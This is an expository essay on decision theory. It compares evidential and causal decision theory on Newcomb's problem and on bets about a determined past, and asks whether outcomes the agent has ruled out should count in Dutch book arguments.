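# Outcomes an agent has ruled out: their place in decision theory and in Dutch book arguments

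## Decision tables, two decision theories and ruled-out outcomes

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure what her choices will lead to. The usual method is to list the acts open to her, list the ways the world might be, put a value on each combination, and rank the acts by a weighted average of those values. Decision theorists largely agree on this method but disagree about the weights. In evidential decision theory (EDT), the weights reflect what an act indicates about the world, while in causal decision theory (CDT) they reflect the agent's beliefs about matters her act does not influence.

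The difference matters when an agent thinks that an act and a state of the world are each possible but is certain that they will not occur together. Suppose she believes that the past and the laws of nature already settle whether she will accept a bet. She may not know which she will do, but she can still be certain that she will not accept the bet in a world whose past guarantees that she declines it. EDT gives that combination no weight, while CDT gives it some, sometimes enough to favour a bet that she is certain to lose.

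### Acts, states and outcomes

A decision table has a row for each act and a column for each state of the world. Each cell represents an act-state pair, which is a given act performed in a given state. Each pair has an outcome, and each outcome has a utility, a number for how much the agent values it. Her credence in a proposition is her degree of belief in it, from 0 to 1. An act's expected utility is a weighted sum of the utilities in its row, with weights that sum to 1.

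Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has a simple example. A student is wondering whether to study for an exam, and her utilities are these:

| | Will pass | Won't pass |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 |

Not studying is better in both columns, so she concludes that studying is a waste of effort. Her reasoning is bad because studying affects whether she passes. Schwarz supposes that she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

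Another repair is to change the columns, so that each one describes how passing depends on studying. Suppose she has credence 0.2 that she would pass either way, 0.7 that she would pass only if she studied, and 0.1 that she would fail either way:

| | Pass either way (0.2) | Pass only by studying (0.7) | Fail either way (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 | −2 |

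The expected utilities are again 0.1 and −0.6, but the student's argument for idleness no longer works, because studying is now better in the middle column. Her choice also does not affect which column is true, since studying may get her through the exam but does not change whether she is someone who needs to study.

The philosopher David Lewis called columns of this second sort dependency hypotheses. Each is a complete hypothesis about how outcomes depend on the available acts. In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) follow Lewis in treating each one as a set of conditionals, one for each act, of the form "if I were to do this, that outcome would result".

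### The two formulas

Let A be an act, let K range over the dependency hypotheses, and let u(A,K) be the utility of doing A when K is true. Cr stands for credence. EDT ranks acts by

V(A) = Σ Cr(K|A) · u(A,K),

where the sum runs over all the states K. The weight Cr(K|A) is the agent's credence in K conditional on her doing A. It equals Cr(A and K) divided by Cr(A), so it has a value only if Cr(A) is above zero. V(A) measures how good the news would be if the agent learned that she was going to do A.

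CDT ranks acts by

U(A) = Σ Cr(K) · u(A,K).

Here the weight is the agent's unconditional credence in K, which is the same for every act. The formula does not mention causation because the choice of columns already accounts for it. In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren (2021) see an advantage in being able to use Lewis's framework without adopting a particular analysis of causation. If an act has only a chance of producing various outcomes under some hypothesis, the chance-weighted average of their utilities replaces u(A,K).

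Some other formulations of CDT replace Cr(K) with the agent's credence that a state would obtain if she performed the act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the versions give the same recommendations wherever their background assumptions hold. Lewis's version is convenient here because its weights attach directly to columns.

The causal formula works only with the right columns. In the student's original table, it would give not studying the higher expected utility whatever her credence in passing. EDT works with any set of states, as Schwarz shows, provided that each act-state pair settles everything the agent cares about. Both formulas therefore work on a table of dependency hypotheses, so one can compare them cell by cell.

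The two theories agree whenever Cr(K|A) = Cr(K) for every act A and dependency hypothesis K, that is, when the agent's act gives her no evidence about which dependency hypothesis is true. The numbers above for the exam meet this condition. They would not if the student took her own diligence as a sign that she was the sort of person who passes whether or not she studies. Her studying would then be evidence of something it did not cause, and the two theories could disagree.

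### Newcomb's problem

The standard case in which the two theories recommend different choices is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after its inventor, the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Yesterday a predictor with a record of 99% accuracy forecast her choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if the forecast was one-boxing and left it empty if the forecast was two-boxing. Nothing she does now affects the contents.

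| | Opaque box holds $1,000,000 | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The columns are dependency hypotheses, since each of them fixes what either act would yield and neither act influences them. Let utility equal dollars, and suppose the agent is 99% confident that the prediction is right whichever act she performs. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, works out the evidential values:

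V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

EDT favours one-boxing by a wide margin, and would still favour it if the predictor were only slightly better than chance. With accuracy p, the expected value is 1,000,000p for one-boxing and 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p for two-boxing, so one-boxing has the higher value whenever p exceeds 0.5005.

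For CDT the predictor's accuracy drops out. Let q be the agent's unconditional credence that the million is in the box:

U(one box) = 1,000,000q

U(both boxes) = 1,001,000q + 1,000(1 − q) = 1,000,000q + 1,000

Two-boxing is better by exactly $1,000, whatever q is.

This result rests on the principle of causal dominance, by which one act is better than another if it does better in every state and the acts do not influence which state obtains. Two-boxing does better by $1,000 whether or not the million is there. CDT always respects the principle because it applies the same weights to both rows, and the dominant row has the larger number in every column that counts. The student who gave up studying also appealed to dominance, but the principle did not apply because her acts influenced which state obtained.

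Another argument for two-boxing appeals to the advice of someone better informed. Schwarz imagines a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and can signal which choice would pay more. The friend will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full, and the agent knows this without seeing the signal. It is hard to see why the agent should do the opposite of what she knows a well-informed friend would advise.

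Defenders of one-boxing usually argue that one-boxers nearly always leave with a million and two-boxers with a thousand, so one-boxing looks like the better way to get money. Causal theorists reply that the one-boxers were lucky in the options they had. Schwarz compares them to people who fly business class, who are richer on average than people who fly economy but did not get rich by buying the ticket. Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, first published in 1981, describes one-boxing as the product of a policy of "managing the news" about matters beyond the agent's control. Philosophers have not settled the dispute.

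EDT and CDT can conflict even without a predictor. Suppose someone believes that smoking does not cause cancer, but that a single gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. In Schwarz's version, she values smoking at 1 and cancer at −10, and has credence 0.8 that she will get cancer given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she does not. Then V(smoke) = 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7, and V(don't smoke) = 0.2 × (−10) = −2, so EDT favours abstaining. CDT favours smoking because, given her beliefs about what causes cancer, smoking leaves her better off by 1 whether or not she has the gene.

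### Ruled-out outcomes

In all these examples, the agent rules out none of the outcomes in the table. If the predictor is 99% accurate and the agent has credence 0.5 that she will take both boxes, her credence that she will take both and find the million is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. Causal theorists can say that this outcome is unlikely but still belongs in the calculation.

Some tables contain a cell that the agent does not leave open. The outcome of an act-state pair is a ruled-out outcome when

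Cr(A and K) = 0, while Cr(A) > 0 and Cr(K) > 0.

She is certain that A and K will not occur together, but she has not ruled out either the act or the state on its own. A live outcome is one that she has not ruled out. Whether an outcome is live depends on what the agent believes, so two people facing the same bets may have different live outcomes.

A ruled-out outcome differs from an outcome in a state with zero credence. If Cr(K) = 0, the agent has dismissed the whole column. The causal weight, Cr(K), is then zero, and so is the evidential weight, Cr(K|A), for any act A with positive credence, because Cr(A and K) cannot exceed Cr(K). The state has no weight in either theory and can be deleted from the table.

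With a ruled-out outcome the column stays and only one cell in it is in question. The evidential weight is

Cr(K|A) = Cr(A and K) / Cr(A) = 0 / Cr(A) = 0.

The causal weight is Cr(K), which is positive by the definition just given. So EDT automatically drops the outcome, while CDT keeps it at the full weight of its column. Sandgren and Williamson note that standard CDT gives an outcome zero weight only if the agent has zero credence in the entire state.

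A simplified version of one of their cases shows what this can do. An agent may accept or decline a bet on H, a proposition about the distant past. If she accepts, she wins $100 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. If she declines, she gets nothing. She is certain that H, together with the laws of nature, determines that she will decline. Her credences in the four act-state pairs might be as follows, with the payoffs alongside:

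| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | credence 0; $100 | credence 0.4; −$10 |
| Decline | credence 0.5; $0 | credence 0.1; $0 |

Adding down the columns, she has credence 0.5 in H and 0.5 in its falsity. Adding along the rows, she has credence 0.4 that she will accept and 0.6 that she will decline. The $100 is a ruled-out outcome. Declining is worth 0 on either theory, and for accepting the formulas give

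V(accept) = 0 × 100 + 1 × (−10) = −10

U(accept) = 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−10) = 45.

By CDT she should accept. Yet she is certain that if she accepts she will lose $10.

The table also shows where CDT's weight on the $100 comes from. Her credence of 0.5 in H lies entirely in the bottom row, where H is true and she declines. CDT carries that credence over to the top row because accepting would not change the past, so if H is true, it would still have been true had she accepted. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Arif Ahmed uses this feature to argue against CDT, with bets on which it favours a sure loss over a sure gain. He considers the reply that the table should omit outcomes the agent knows she will not get, and answers that a causal theorist has no right to omit them. As long as the agent has some credence that the state obtains and that she will perform the other act, the causal formula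 gives the ruled-out outcome positive weight, so insisting on the shorter table means abandoning the theory.

### The exclusion rule

The proposal that Ahmed rejects on the causal theorist's behalf, which we can call the exclusion rule, is still a natural one. It gives ruled-out outcomes zero weight when an agent evaluates an act. In the bet on H, the rule removes the $100 from the evaluation of accepting. The $10 loss is then the only remaining outcome of accepting and gets the full weight of 1, so declining ranks higher.

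The rule does not specify how to redistribute the weight it removes. This makes no difference in a table with two states, because if one of an act's outcomes is ruled out, the other must have weight 1, which is also the weight EDT gives it. With three states, the rule leaves some freedom. Suppose that A is incompatible with K₁, and that the agent's unconditional credences in K₁, K₂ and K₃ are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose also that A is strong evidence for K₂ over K₃, so that her credences conditional on A are 0, 0.9 and 0.1. EDT uses these conditional credences as the weights. The exclusion rule permits them, but it also permits 0, 0.6 and 0.4, which keep K₂ and K₃ in their original ratio of three to two despite the evidence A provides for K₂ over K₃.

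So the exclusion rule does not mathematically entail EDT. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, it excludes no outcomes, and someone who accepts it can still take both boxes. It is less clear that a causal theorist can justify the rule without giving up her theory. On EDT, the $100 should not count because accepting the bet would be conclusive evidence that H is false. If the causal theorist gives the same reason, she has let evidence of this kind decide one case and needs to explain why it should not also decide Newcomb's problem. Sandgren and Williamson think she has a different reason, which is that it is futile to try to bring about an outcome that would require breaking the laws of nature. The question is whether that reason is independent of the evidential one, or whether anyone who accepts the exclusion rule must in the end accept EDT.

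## Testing a rule for bets that are certain to lose

Giving weight to ruled-out outcomes can lead an agent to accept a bet that she is certain to lose. Philosophers usually treat willingness to accept such bets as a sign that something is wrong, either with the agent's credences or with how she acts on them. This suggests testing the exclusion rule by checking whether an agent who breaks it is open to certain losses and whether an agent who follows it is safe from them. The test relies on a notion of certain loss that a causal theorist may well question. Two cases from the literature illustrate the dispute, one in which the agent must take one of two bets and one in which she may decline.

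### Ahmed's bet on the past

In Arif Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory is false*, an agent called Suzie must take one of two bets on a proposition P. In Bet 1 she stakes $1 at odds of 10 to 1, and in Bet 2 she stakes $10 at odds of 1 to 10.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | $1 | −$10 |

P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that Suzie now takes Bet 2. Ahmed has her choose by raising or lowering her hand, and he states P in terms of the hand alone so that P does not refer to itself. Suzie believes that the distant past and the laws determine her choice. She doesn't yet know which bet she will take, but she is certain that P is true if she takes Bet 2 and false if she takes Bet 1.

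The reference to the actual laws puts P outside her influence. If we ask what would have been true had she chosen differently, P still concerns the laws of our own world, so its truth depends only on what the world was like on that distant Christmas Day. P and its negation can therefore serve as dependency hypotheses. If c is Suzie's credence in P, the causal values are

U(Bet 1) = 10c − (1 − c) = 11c − 1

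U(Bet 2) = c − 10(1 − c) = 11c − 10.

CDT prefers Bet 1 by $9 whatever c is, just as it prefers two-boxing by $1,000 in Newcomb's problem. Yet Suzie knows that she will lose $1 if she takes Bet 1 and win $1 if she takes Bet 2. Those are the evidential values of the two bets, so EDT prefers Bet 2. Suzie has ruled out the other two outcomes in the table, the $10 gain and the $10 loss, but without them CDT would have no reason to prefer Bet 1. By repeating the offer, a bookie could take as much money as he liked from someone who followed CDT.

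Sandgren and Williamson discuss a version in which Bet 2 wins $2 instead of $1. In their text, Bet 1 loses $1 if P is false, but in their table it gains $1. Bet 2 has the better live outcome either way. However, Bet 1 is certain to lose only if the text is correct, so Ahmed's payoffs are safer to use.

Ahmed thinks it obvious that Suzie should take Bet 2. He reports that everyone he tried the case on agreed, including causal theorists, who denied that CDT really recommends Bet 1. He also redescribes the choice to make the recommendation look worse. Suppose P is true, so that Suzie is going to take Bet 2. On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, if she were to take Bet 1 instead, the past would have been just as it is until shortly before her choice, and then some small event, such as the firing of a neuron, would have violated the actual laws and moved her hand the other way. So she could win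 the $10 only if the laws failed. The same reasoning applies to the $10 loss, which gives a new table:

| | The laws hold | The laws fail |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | −$1 | $10 |
| Bet 2 | $1 | −$10 |

Bet 1 now looks like a bet at 10 to 1 that something is about to violate the laws of nature, and Suzie is certain that nothing will.

A causal theorist does not have to calculate with this second table. On Lewis's account, the laws would have failed if Suzie had acted differently from how she will act. Which column is true therefore depends on her act, so the columns are not dependency hypotheses. The table therefore does not show that CDT contradicts itself, but it does show what Suzie would be relying on if she took Bet 1 for the $10.

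### Simone's bet

Suzie has to bet, whereas the agent offered the earlier bet on H could decline. That bet was a simplified version of Sandgren and Williamson's case, in which an agent named Simone has credence 0.99 in H and the prize is a car worth $10,000. As before, she loses $10 if she accepts and H is false, and she knows that H and the laws of nature together determine that she will decline.

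| | H is true (0.99) | H is false (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | $10,000 | −$10 |
| Decline | $0 | $0 |

The causal value of accepting is 0.99 × 10,000 − 0.01 × 10 = 9,899.90, so CDT strongly favours it. The evidential value is −10, as in the simplified version. Simone's credences are consistent. Since H guarantees that she declines, her credence of 0.99 in H requires a credence of at least 0.99 that she will decline, so she initially expects to turn the bet down. CDT still recommends accepting, while SDT, Sandgren and Williamson's own theory, recommends declining.

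The option of declining matters because accepting a certain loss is not always a mistake. Hájek's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that a certain loss of a penny is better than a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars. If both of Suzie's bets were certain to lose, she would do well to choose the smaller loss. Her taking Bet 1 looks wrong because she gives up a certain gain for a certain loss. Simone gives up less, since by declining she would only have kept her $10, but her case is closer to those philosophers usually discuss, in which an agent can always refuse to bet.

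### Dutch books and the placing of bets

Hájek defines a Dutch book as a set of bets bought or sold at prices that guarantee a net loss. Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, gives an example. Alan has credence 0.6 that all whales are mammals and credence 0.5 that not all of them are. He therefore considers £0.60 a fair price for a ticket that returns £1 if all whales are mammals, and £0.50 a fair price for a ticket that returns £1 if not all are. If he buys both, he pays £1.10 and gets back £1, whether or not all whales are mammals.

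Alan's credences violate the probability axioms, which require his credences in a proposition and its negation to sum to 1. The Dutch book theorem generalises the example. If an agent's betting prices violate the axioms, someone can make a Dutch book out of bets at those prices. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, that if the prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices is a Dutch book.

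Simone's credences obey the axioms. If she uses them to price bets, she will pay up to $0.99 for a ticket that returns $1 if H is true, and by the converse theorem no finite set of bets at such prices loses both if H is true and if H is false. Her bet on the car fits the theorem, because it wins if H is true. But the theorem covers the possible outcomes of a bet she has already placed. It leaves out the fact that H is false whenever she bets, so she will never hold a winning ticket.

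Hájek notes that an agent's credence in a proposition can differ from the price she should put on a bet on it, for example because she sees a correlation between the proposition's truth and her placing the bet. Simone's credence in H is 0.99, but her credence in H given that she bets on it is 0. EDT prices the bet using her conditional credence, while CDT uses her unconditional credence. So if there is a fault in Simone's willingness to bet, it may lie in her decision rule rather than in her credences.

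In another of Mahtani's examples, Betty knows that someone has just tossed a fair coin, and a bookie offers her an even-money bet on heads, but only if the coin has landed tails. Betty will lose every time she accepts, but Mahtani does not count her as incoherent, since the bookie is exploiting knowledge that she lacks. If Betty knew the bookie's policy, she could infer from the offer that the coin had landed tails, and she would refuse the bet. Simone can't get such a warning from an offer, because the falsity of H is correlated with her accepting the bet, and under CDT she evaluates accepting with the credences she has before she accepts.

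### Which outcomes a certain loss must cover

A Dutch book loses money in every possible outcome, but it is not obvious which outcomes to count as possible. Susan Vineberg observes in *Dutch Book Arguments*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a sure loss has to mean a loss that is certain if the agent places the bets and someone settles them. Simone's option to decline and lose nothing is therefore irrelevant. The question is whether to count the possibility that she accepts and H is true.

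Vineberg discusses a proposal to count a loss as sure only if it does not depend on contingent facts. She considers it because an agent with credence below 1 in something she knows to be true would otherwise be open to a sure loss even if she obeyed the axioms. Under this proposal, Simone's loss is not sure, because it depends on the laws of nature, which could presumably have been different.

However, if the definition counts any loss that could not possibly have failed to occur, it includes people who have done nothing wrong. Hesperus and Phosphorus are both the planet Venus, so they could not have been distinct, and someone who bets that they are distinct is bound to lose. She loses because she does not know some astronomy, and Hájek notes that it may be perfectly rational to be less than certain of such truths.

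Others define the range by what the agent believes. The premise in the blog post *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) is about credences that lead an agent to lose money in every world she considers possible. According to the revised Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the subject, Richard Pettigrew likewise requires the loss to occur in every world that is epistemically possible for the agent, meaning every world compatible with what she is certain of. On this definition Simone's bet is a Dutch book, because H is false and she loses $10 in every world she considers possible in which she has accepted the bet.

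Rachael Briggs and Anna Mahtani propose different tests for separating incoherent credences from merely imperfect ones. Mahtani illustrates the difficulty with Charlotte, who has credence 0.75 that London is a capital city but is only 0.8 confident that this is her credence. She will therefore think it fair to accept £0.80 now in return for paying £1 if her credence about London is 0.75. It is, so she loses £0.20. A bookie who knew only Charlotte's credences could work out that she would accept the bet and lose it, but it is hard to believe that she is incoherent just because she is unsure of her own credence.

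Under Briggs's test, as the revised encyclopedia entry explains it, a Dutch book is a sign of incoherence only if the bets would lose in every possible world, including worlds in which the agent has different credences. Charlotte's bet is therefore not a sign of incoherence, since it would have won if her credence about London had been different. Mahtani's own test is whether the bets would lose under every interpretation of their non-logical words. Charlotte's bet might have won if "credence" had meant something else, but Alan's pair of bets loses £0.10 whatever "whale" and "mammal" mean.

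Neither author discusses Simone, but we can apply their tests to her bet. If the laws of nature could have been different, there is a possible world in which she has her actual credences, H is true, and she accepts the bet and wins the car. Under Mahtani's test, we can also reinterpret H as a truth unrelated to her choice, and she again wins the bet. The table shows whether each agent's loss is certain under each way of settling the range.

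| The bets must lose in | Alan | The bet that Hesperus is not Phosphorus | Charlotte | Simone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every interpretation of the non-logical words | yes | no | no | no |
| every metaphysically possible world | yes | yes | no | no |
| every such world in which the agent has her actual credences | yes | yes | yes | no |
| every world the agent considers possible | yes | no | no | yes |

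Simone's loss is certain only on the last definition, but her bet may still count against CDT. Briggs and Mahtani are looking for a defect in credences that resembles logical inconsistency. Simone's credences have no such defect, so she should pass their tests, but it doesn't follow that she would be right to accept the bet. The result of a test of decision rules should depend on whether an agent can foresee a loss when she chooses. Of these agents, only Simone fully expects to lose the bet she takes, since Charlotte and the amateur astronomer each leave open a possibility in which they gain.

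For testing decision rules, a bet is certain to lose if every live outcome of accepting it is a loss, that is, if the agent loses in every state that she thinks may hold if she accepts. A set of bets is certain to lose if their total payoff is negative in every live outcome of accepting them all.

There is some precedent for a definition on which a loss may depend on contingent facts, provided that the agent knows them. Hájek reports that Jonathan Schaffer uses a Dutch book against people who know that determinism settles some event but still give it an objective chance below 1. According to the revised entry, Christopher Hitchcock thinks it important that the bookie should not have to exploit information the agent lacks, and the definition meets this condition too. Simone's bookie need not know whether H is true, since it is enough for him to know that H rules out her betting, which she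 also knows.

The definition does not by itself refute CDT, because a causal theorist can admit that Suzie's loss is certain and still deny that she chose badly. Once Suzie has taken Bet 1 and lost $1, the theorist can say that P was false all along and that Bet 2 would have lost her $10. Hájek mentions Patrick Maher's distinction between accepting a sure loss and choosing a dominated act. Maher considers only the second irrational. Bet 2 does worse than Bet 1 in every column, so Bet 1 is not dominated.

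This defence depends on counting ruled-out outcomes. Before she chooses, Suzie is certain that taking Bet 2 will not lose her $10, because she will take it only if P is true. If she takes Bet 1, the theorist is right that Bet 2 would have lost her $10, but she had already ruled out that outcome when she chose. So the critic of CDT who appeals to certain loss does not have an entirely independent argument for the exclusion rule. The appeal does show that a causal theorist who resists the rule has to accept that an agent may rationally choose a loss she foresees over a gain she foresees.

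### Strict coherence

Another kind of Dutch book argument requires agents to take account of possible outcomes even when they give those outcomes credence zero. Hájek traces it to a 1955 paper by Abner Shimony. A semi-Dutch book is a set of bets on which the agent loses in at least one possible outcome and gains in none. Shimony showed in effect that an agent is open to a semi-Dutch book unless she is strictly coherent, meaning that she obeys the probability axioms and has credence 1 in one proposition given another only if the second entails the first.

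The blog post *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) gives an example with a single bet. Suppose an agent has credence zero in a proposition that might be true. Her credences allow her to sell, for £0, a ticket that requires her to pay £1 if the proposition is true. She cannot gain anything by selling it, and she could lose £1. Refusing to sell is therefore at least as good as selling in every possible world, and better in some.

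This argument counts against the exclusion rule. It is logically possible that Simone accepts the bet and H is true, so if she were strictly coherent, she would give that combination some credence, and the rule would have no outcome to exclude. Even then, EDT would recommend a bet like hers if the prize were large enough. If her credence in H, given that she accepts, were one in a million instead of zero, EDT would recommend staking $10 for any prize above $9,999,990. She would be almost certain to lose, though not completely certain.

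But the argument for strict coherence is much weaker than the argument against Alan. Hájek observes that strict coherence conflicts with conditionalization, the standard rule for learning from evidence. An agent who follows this rule and learns that it is raining becomes certain that it is raining, although this is not a truth of logic. Hájek also points out that an agent open to a semi-Dutch book can consistently reply that the losing outcome is logically possible but does not worry her, because she is fully confident that it will not occur.

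That reply creates a problem for the defender of CDT. If Simone may disregard a possible loss because she is certain that it will not occur, it is hard to see why she should count a possible gain that she is equally certain will not occur. Someone who rejects Shimony's argument on Hájek's grounds has already let the agent's certainties decide which outcomes matter to her. To keep the car in the calculation, a causal theorist needs a further reason either to treat ruled-out gains differently from ruled-out losses or to count both.

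### From positive weight to certain loss

The two cases so far concern CDT, but the problem is more general. Let a bet have M as its outcome in a state K and −1 as its outcome in every other state, and suppose that the agent has ruled out accepting the bet in K. Suppose also that her decision rule gives the outcome in K a fixed positive weight w when she evaluates accepting. The weights for an act sum to 1, so the value of accepting is

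wM − (1 − w).

Declining has value 0. She will therefore accept whenever

M > (1 − w)/w.

This number is finite for any w above zero, so a bookie who sets the prize can always make it large enough. The prize must be above 1 if w is 0.5, and above 999 if w is 0.001. The bookie can safely offer a very large sum because he will never have to pay it. Simone's weight on the car is 0.99, so with a $10 stake she would accept the bet for any prize worth more than about ten cents.

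The result holds even if prizes are limited. If no outcome is worth more than some amount B to the agent, the bookie can fix the prize at B and reduce the loss from 1 to L. The agent accepts whenever L is below wB/(1 − w), which is positive as long as w and B are. She is then certain to lose a small amount, and the bookie can repeat the offer.

Now suppose the rule gives weight only to live outcomes. If a bet is certain to lose, every live outcome of accepting it is negative, so their weighted average is also negative, and declining, which is worth 0, is better. The exclusion rule does not specify how to distribute the weight among the live outcomes, but any distribution gives this result.

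The same reasoning applies when the agent must choose between bets. A weighted average cannot be larger than the largest number in it or smaller than the smallest. So if the best live outcome of one act is worse than the worst live outcome of another, a rule that gives weight only to live outcomes ranks the second act higher. In Suzie's case each bet has one live outcome, −$1 for Bet 1 and $1 for Bet 2, so any such rule ranks Bet 2 higher.

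So if an agent's decision rule gives each outcome a fixed weight, following the exclusion rule is necessary and sufficient for the agent never to prefer a certainly losing bet to declining. It is necessary because the bookie can make the prize on a ruled-out outcome large enough to offset any positive weight, however small. It is sufficient because an average of losses is a loss. A causal theorist who wants to avoid certain losses must therefore give ruled-out outcomes no weight at all, or deny that their weights stay fixed.

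The sufficiency result applies to one decision at a time. It also applies to a package of bets if the agent considers the package as a single act. But an agent who evaluates bets one by one could accept several that lose money together, because each may have a live outcome in which she wins. Some Dutch books against causal decision theorists have this form, and they use a fallible predictor, so no outcome is ruled out.

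### The reply from deliberation

The assumption that w is fixed is questionable for CDT, where w is the agent's credence in K. As Simone comes to favour the bet, she gets evidence that she will accept it, which is evidence that H is false, so her weight on the car ought to fall. Brian Skyrms developed a theory of deliberation in which an agent's inclinations change her credences and her new credences change her inclinations, and James Joyce has used it to defend CDT. On this view, Simone should not act on her initial calculation, because it uses a credence in H that she will no longer have once she takes account of her inclination to accept the bet.

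To see where the process ends, suppose that Simone declines just when H holds. This is a little more than Sandgren and Williamson stipulate, since in their version H guarantees that she declines but she might decline even if H is false. With the added assumption, her credence in H always equals her credence that she will decline. Call it h. The value of accepting is

U(accept) = 10,000h − 10(1 − h) = 10,010h − 10,

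which is zero when h = 10/10,010 = 1/1001.

| Credence in H | Credence that she will accept | U(accept) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | $9,899.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $4,995.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | $90.10 |
| 1/1001 | 1000/1001 | $0.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | −$9.00 |

While h is above 1/1001, accepting looks better than declining, so Simone leans further towards accepting and h falls. If h drops below 1/1001, declining looks better and h rises again. The process therefore settles at 1/1001, where the two acts have the same value.

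With this reply, CDT no longer requires Simone to take the bet, but it still permits her to. That is enough for a Dutch book, which needs only bets that are acceptable by the agent's own standards. When her deliberation settles, her credence that she will accept is 1000/1001, or about 99.9%. If that is also the actual probability that she will accept, her expected loss is about $9.99, whereas declining would have cost her nothing. Sandgren and Williamson argue along these lines that indifference is the wrong attitude, because accepting is impermissible, and that a mixed strategy that gives some probability to accepting would be equally wrong.

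Oddly, the larger the prize Simone is certain not to get, the surer she becomes that she will take the bet. If the bet pays M when H holds and loses 1 otherwise, her deliberation settles when her credence in H is 1/(M + 1), so her credence that she will accept is M/(M + 1). Relaxing the assumption that she declines just when H holds makes little difference. For example, if M is 1000 and H accounts for only half of her credence in declining, her deliberation settles when she is 999/1001 sure that she will accept.

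The reply achieves even less in Suzie's case, because deliberation does not lead her to indifference. Simone becomes indifferent because the ranking of her acts changes at a certain credence in H. Suzie's ranking never changes, since Bet 1 is better than Bet 2 by 9 at every credence in P. If she starts with credence 0.5 in P, CDT values the bets at 4.5 and −4.5, and she leans towards Bet 1. This is evidence against P, so her credence falls, say to 0.1, and the values become 0.1 and −8.9. She then leans further towards Bet 1. As her credence in P approaches zero, the values approach −1 and −10.

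By then Suzie expects to lose $1, and she prefers Bet 1 only because CDT rates Bet 2 as a larger loss. Yet she remains certain that she will win $1 if she takes Bet 2. The low value of Bet 2 comes from an outcome she has ruled out, in which she takes it and P is false. CDT gives that outcome a weight of 1 − c, which rises towards 1 as deliberation moves her towards Bet 1.

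## Deciding which outcomes are ruled out

Suzie and Simone are certain that the past and the laws of nature settle their choices, but most people have no such certainty. An agent might be very confident, but not certain, that a particular past would prevent her from accepting a bet. Or she might trust a prophecy completely and so be certain that she will not win the bet. Before applying the exclusion rule in either case, we have to decide how sure an agent must be to drop an outcome and whether the source of her certainty matters.

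### How sure the agent must be

Sandgren and Williamson rule out outcomes that would break the laws of nature, because pursuing them would be futile. They take no position on how confident the agent must be that an outcome would break these laws, but they describe several standards that a defender of their theory could adopt.

The strict standard requires the agent to have credence 1 that the outcome would involve a violation of the laws. Since nothing violates the actual laws, an agent who meets this standard should also have credence 0 in the act-state pair. The converse fails, because she might have credence 0 in a pair for reasons unrelated to the laws.

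In a footnote, Sandgren and Williamson mention an even stricter test for agents who give credence zero to things that could happen, such as a fair coin landing heads on every toss in an endless series. Under this test, which we can call the possibility standard, an agent may drop an outcome only if it does not occur lawfully in any world she leaves open. Suppose Simone thinks she could accept her bet with H true only if such a coin landed heads for ever. She has credence zero in accepting the bet with H true, but this happens in some world she leaves open, so the $10,000 car stays in her calculation at the full weight of 0.99. Under CDT, she should then accept a bet that she has credence 1 of losing. The possibility standard therefore does not exclude some outcomes that count as ruled out when certainty means credence 1.

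Under a threshold standard, an agent rules out an outcome when she has high credence, say above 0.95, that it would involve a violation. Under a knowledge standard, she rules it out when she knows that it would.

The standards differ in Sandgren and Williamson's variant of the bet on the past. As in Ahmed's version, if P is true, Bet 1 wins $10 and Bet 2 wins $1, and if P is false, Bet 1 loses $1 and Bet 2 loses $10. But Suzie now has credence 0.99, not 1, that P determines that she takes Bet 2, and credence 0.99 that P's falsity determines that she takes Bet 1. She may be unsure whether the true theory is deterministic, or she may be sure of laws that are deterministic except for an occasional chance event. Sandgren and Williamson treat these two cases alike, but leave open what to do if P merely gives Bet 2 a chance of 0.99.

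Under the strict standard, Suzie can no longer drop any of the four outcomes. Each counts at its causal weight, so Bet 1 is better by $9, as it is for ordinary CDT. With a threshold of 0.95, she drops the $10 gain and the $10 loss, which leaves −$1 for Bet 1 and $1 for Bet 2.

EDT needs one more piece of information. Suppose that her credence in P is 0.01 given that she takes Bet 1 and 0.99 given that she takes Bet 2. Then

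V(Bet 1) = 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × (−1) = −0.89

V(Bet 2) = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−10) = 0.89.

| Rule | Original bet | 0.99 variant |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with no exclusions | Bet 1 | Bet 1 |
| Possibility standard | Bet 2 | Bet 1 |
| Strict standard | Bet 2 | Bet 1 |
| Threshold of 0.95 | Bet 2 | Bet 2 |
| Knowledge standard | Bet 2 | Bet 2 if she knows that the other outcomes would break the laws, otherwise Bet 1 |
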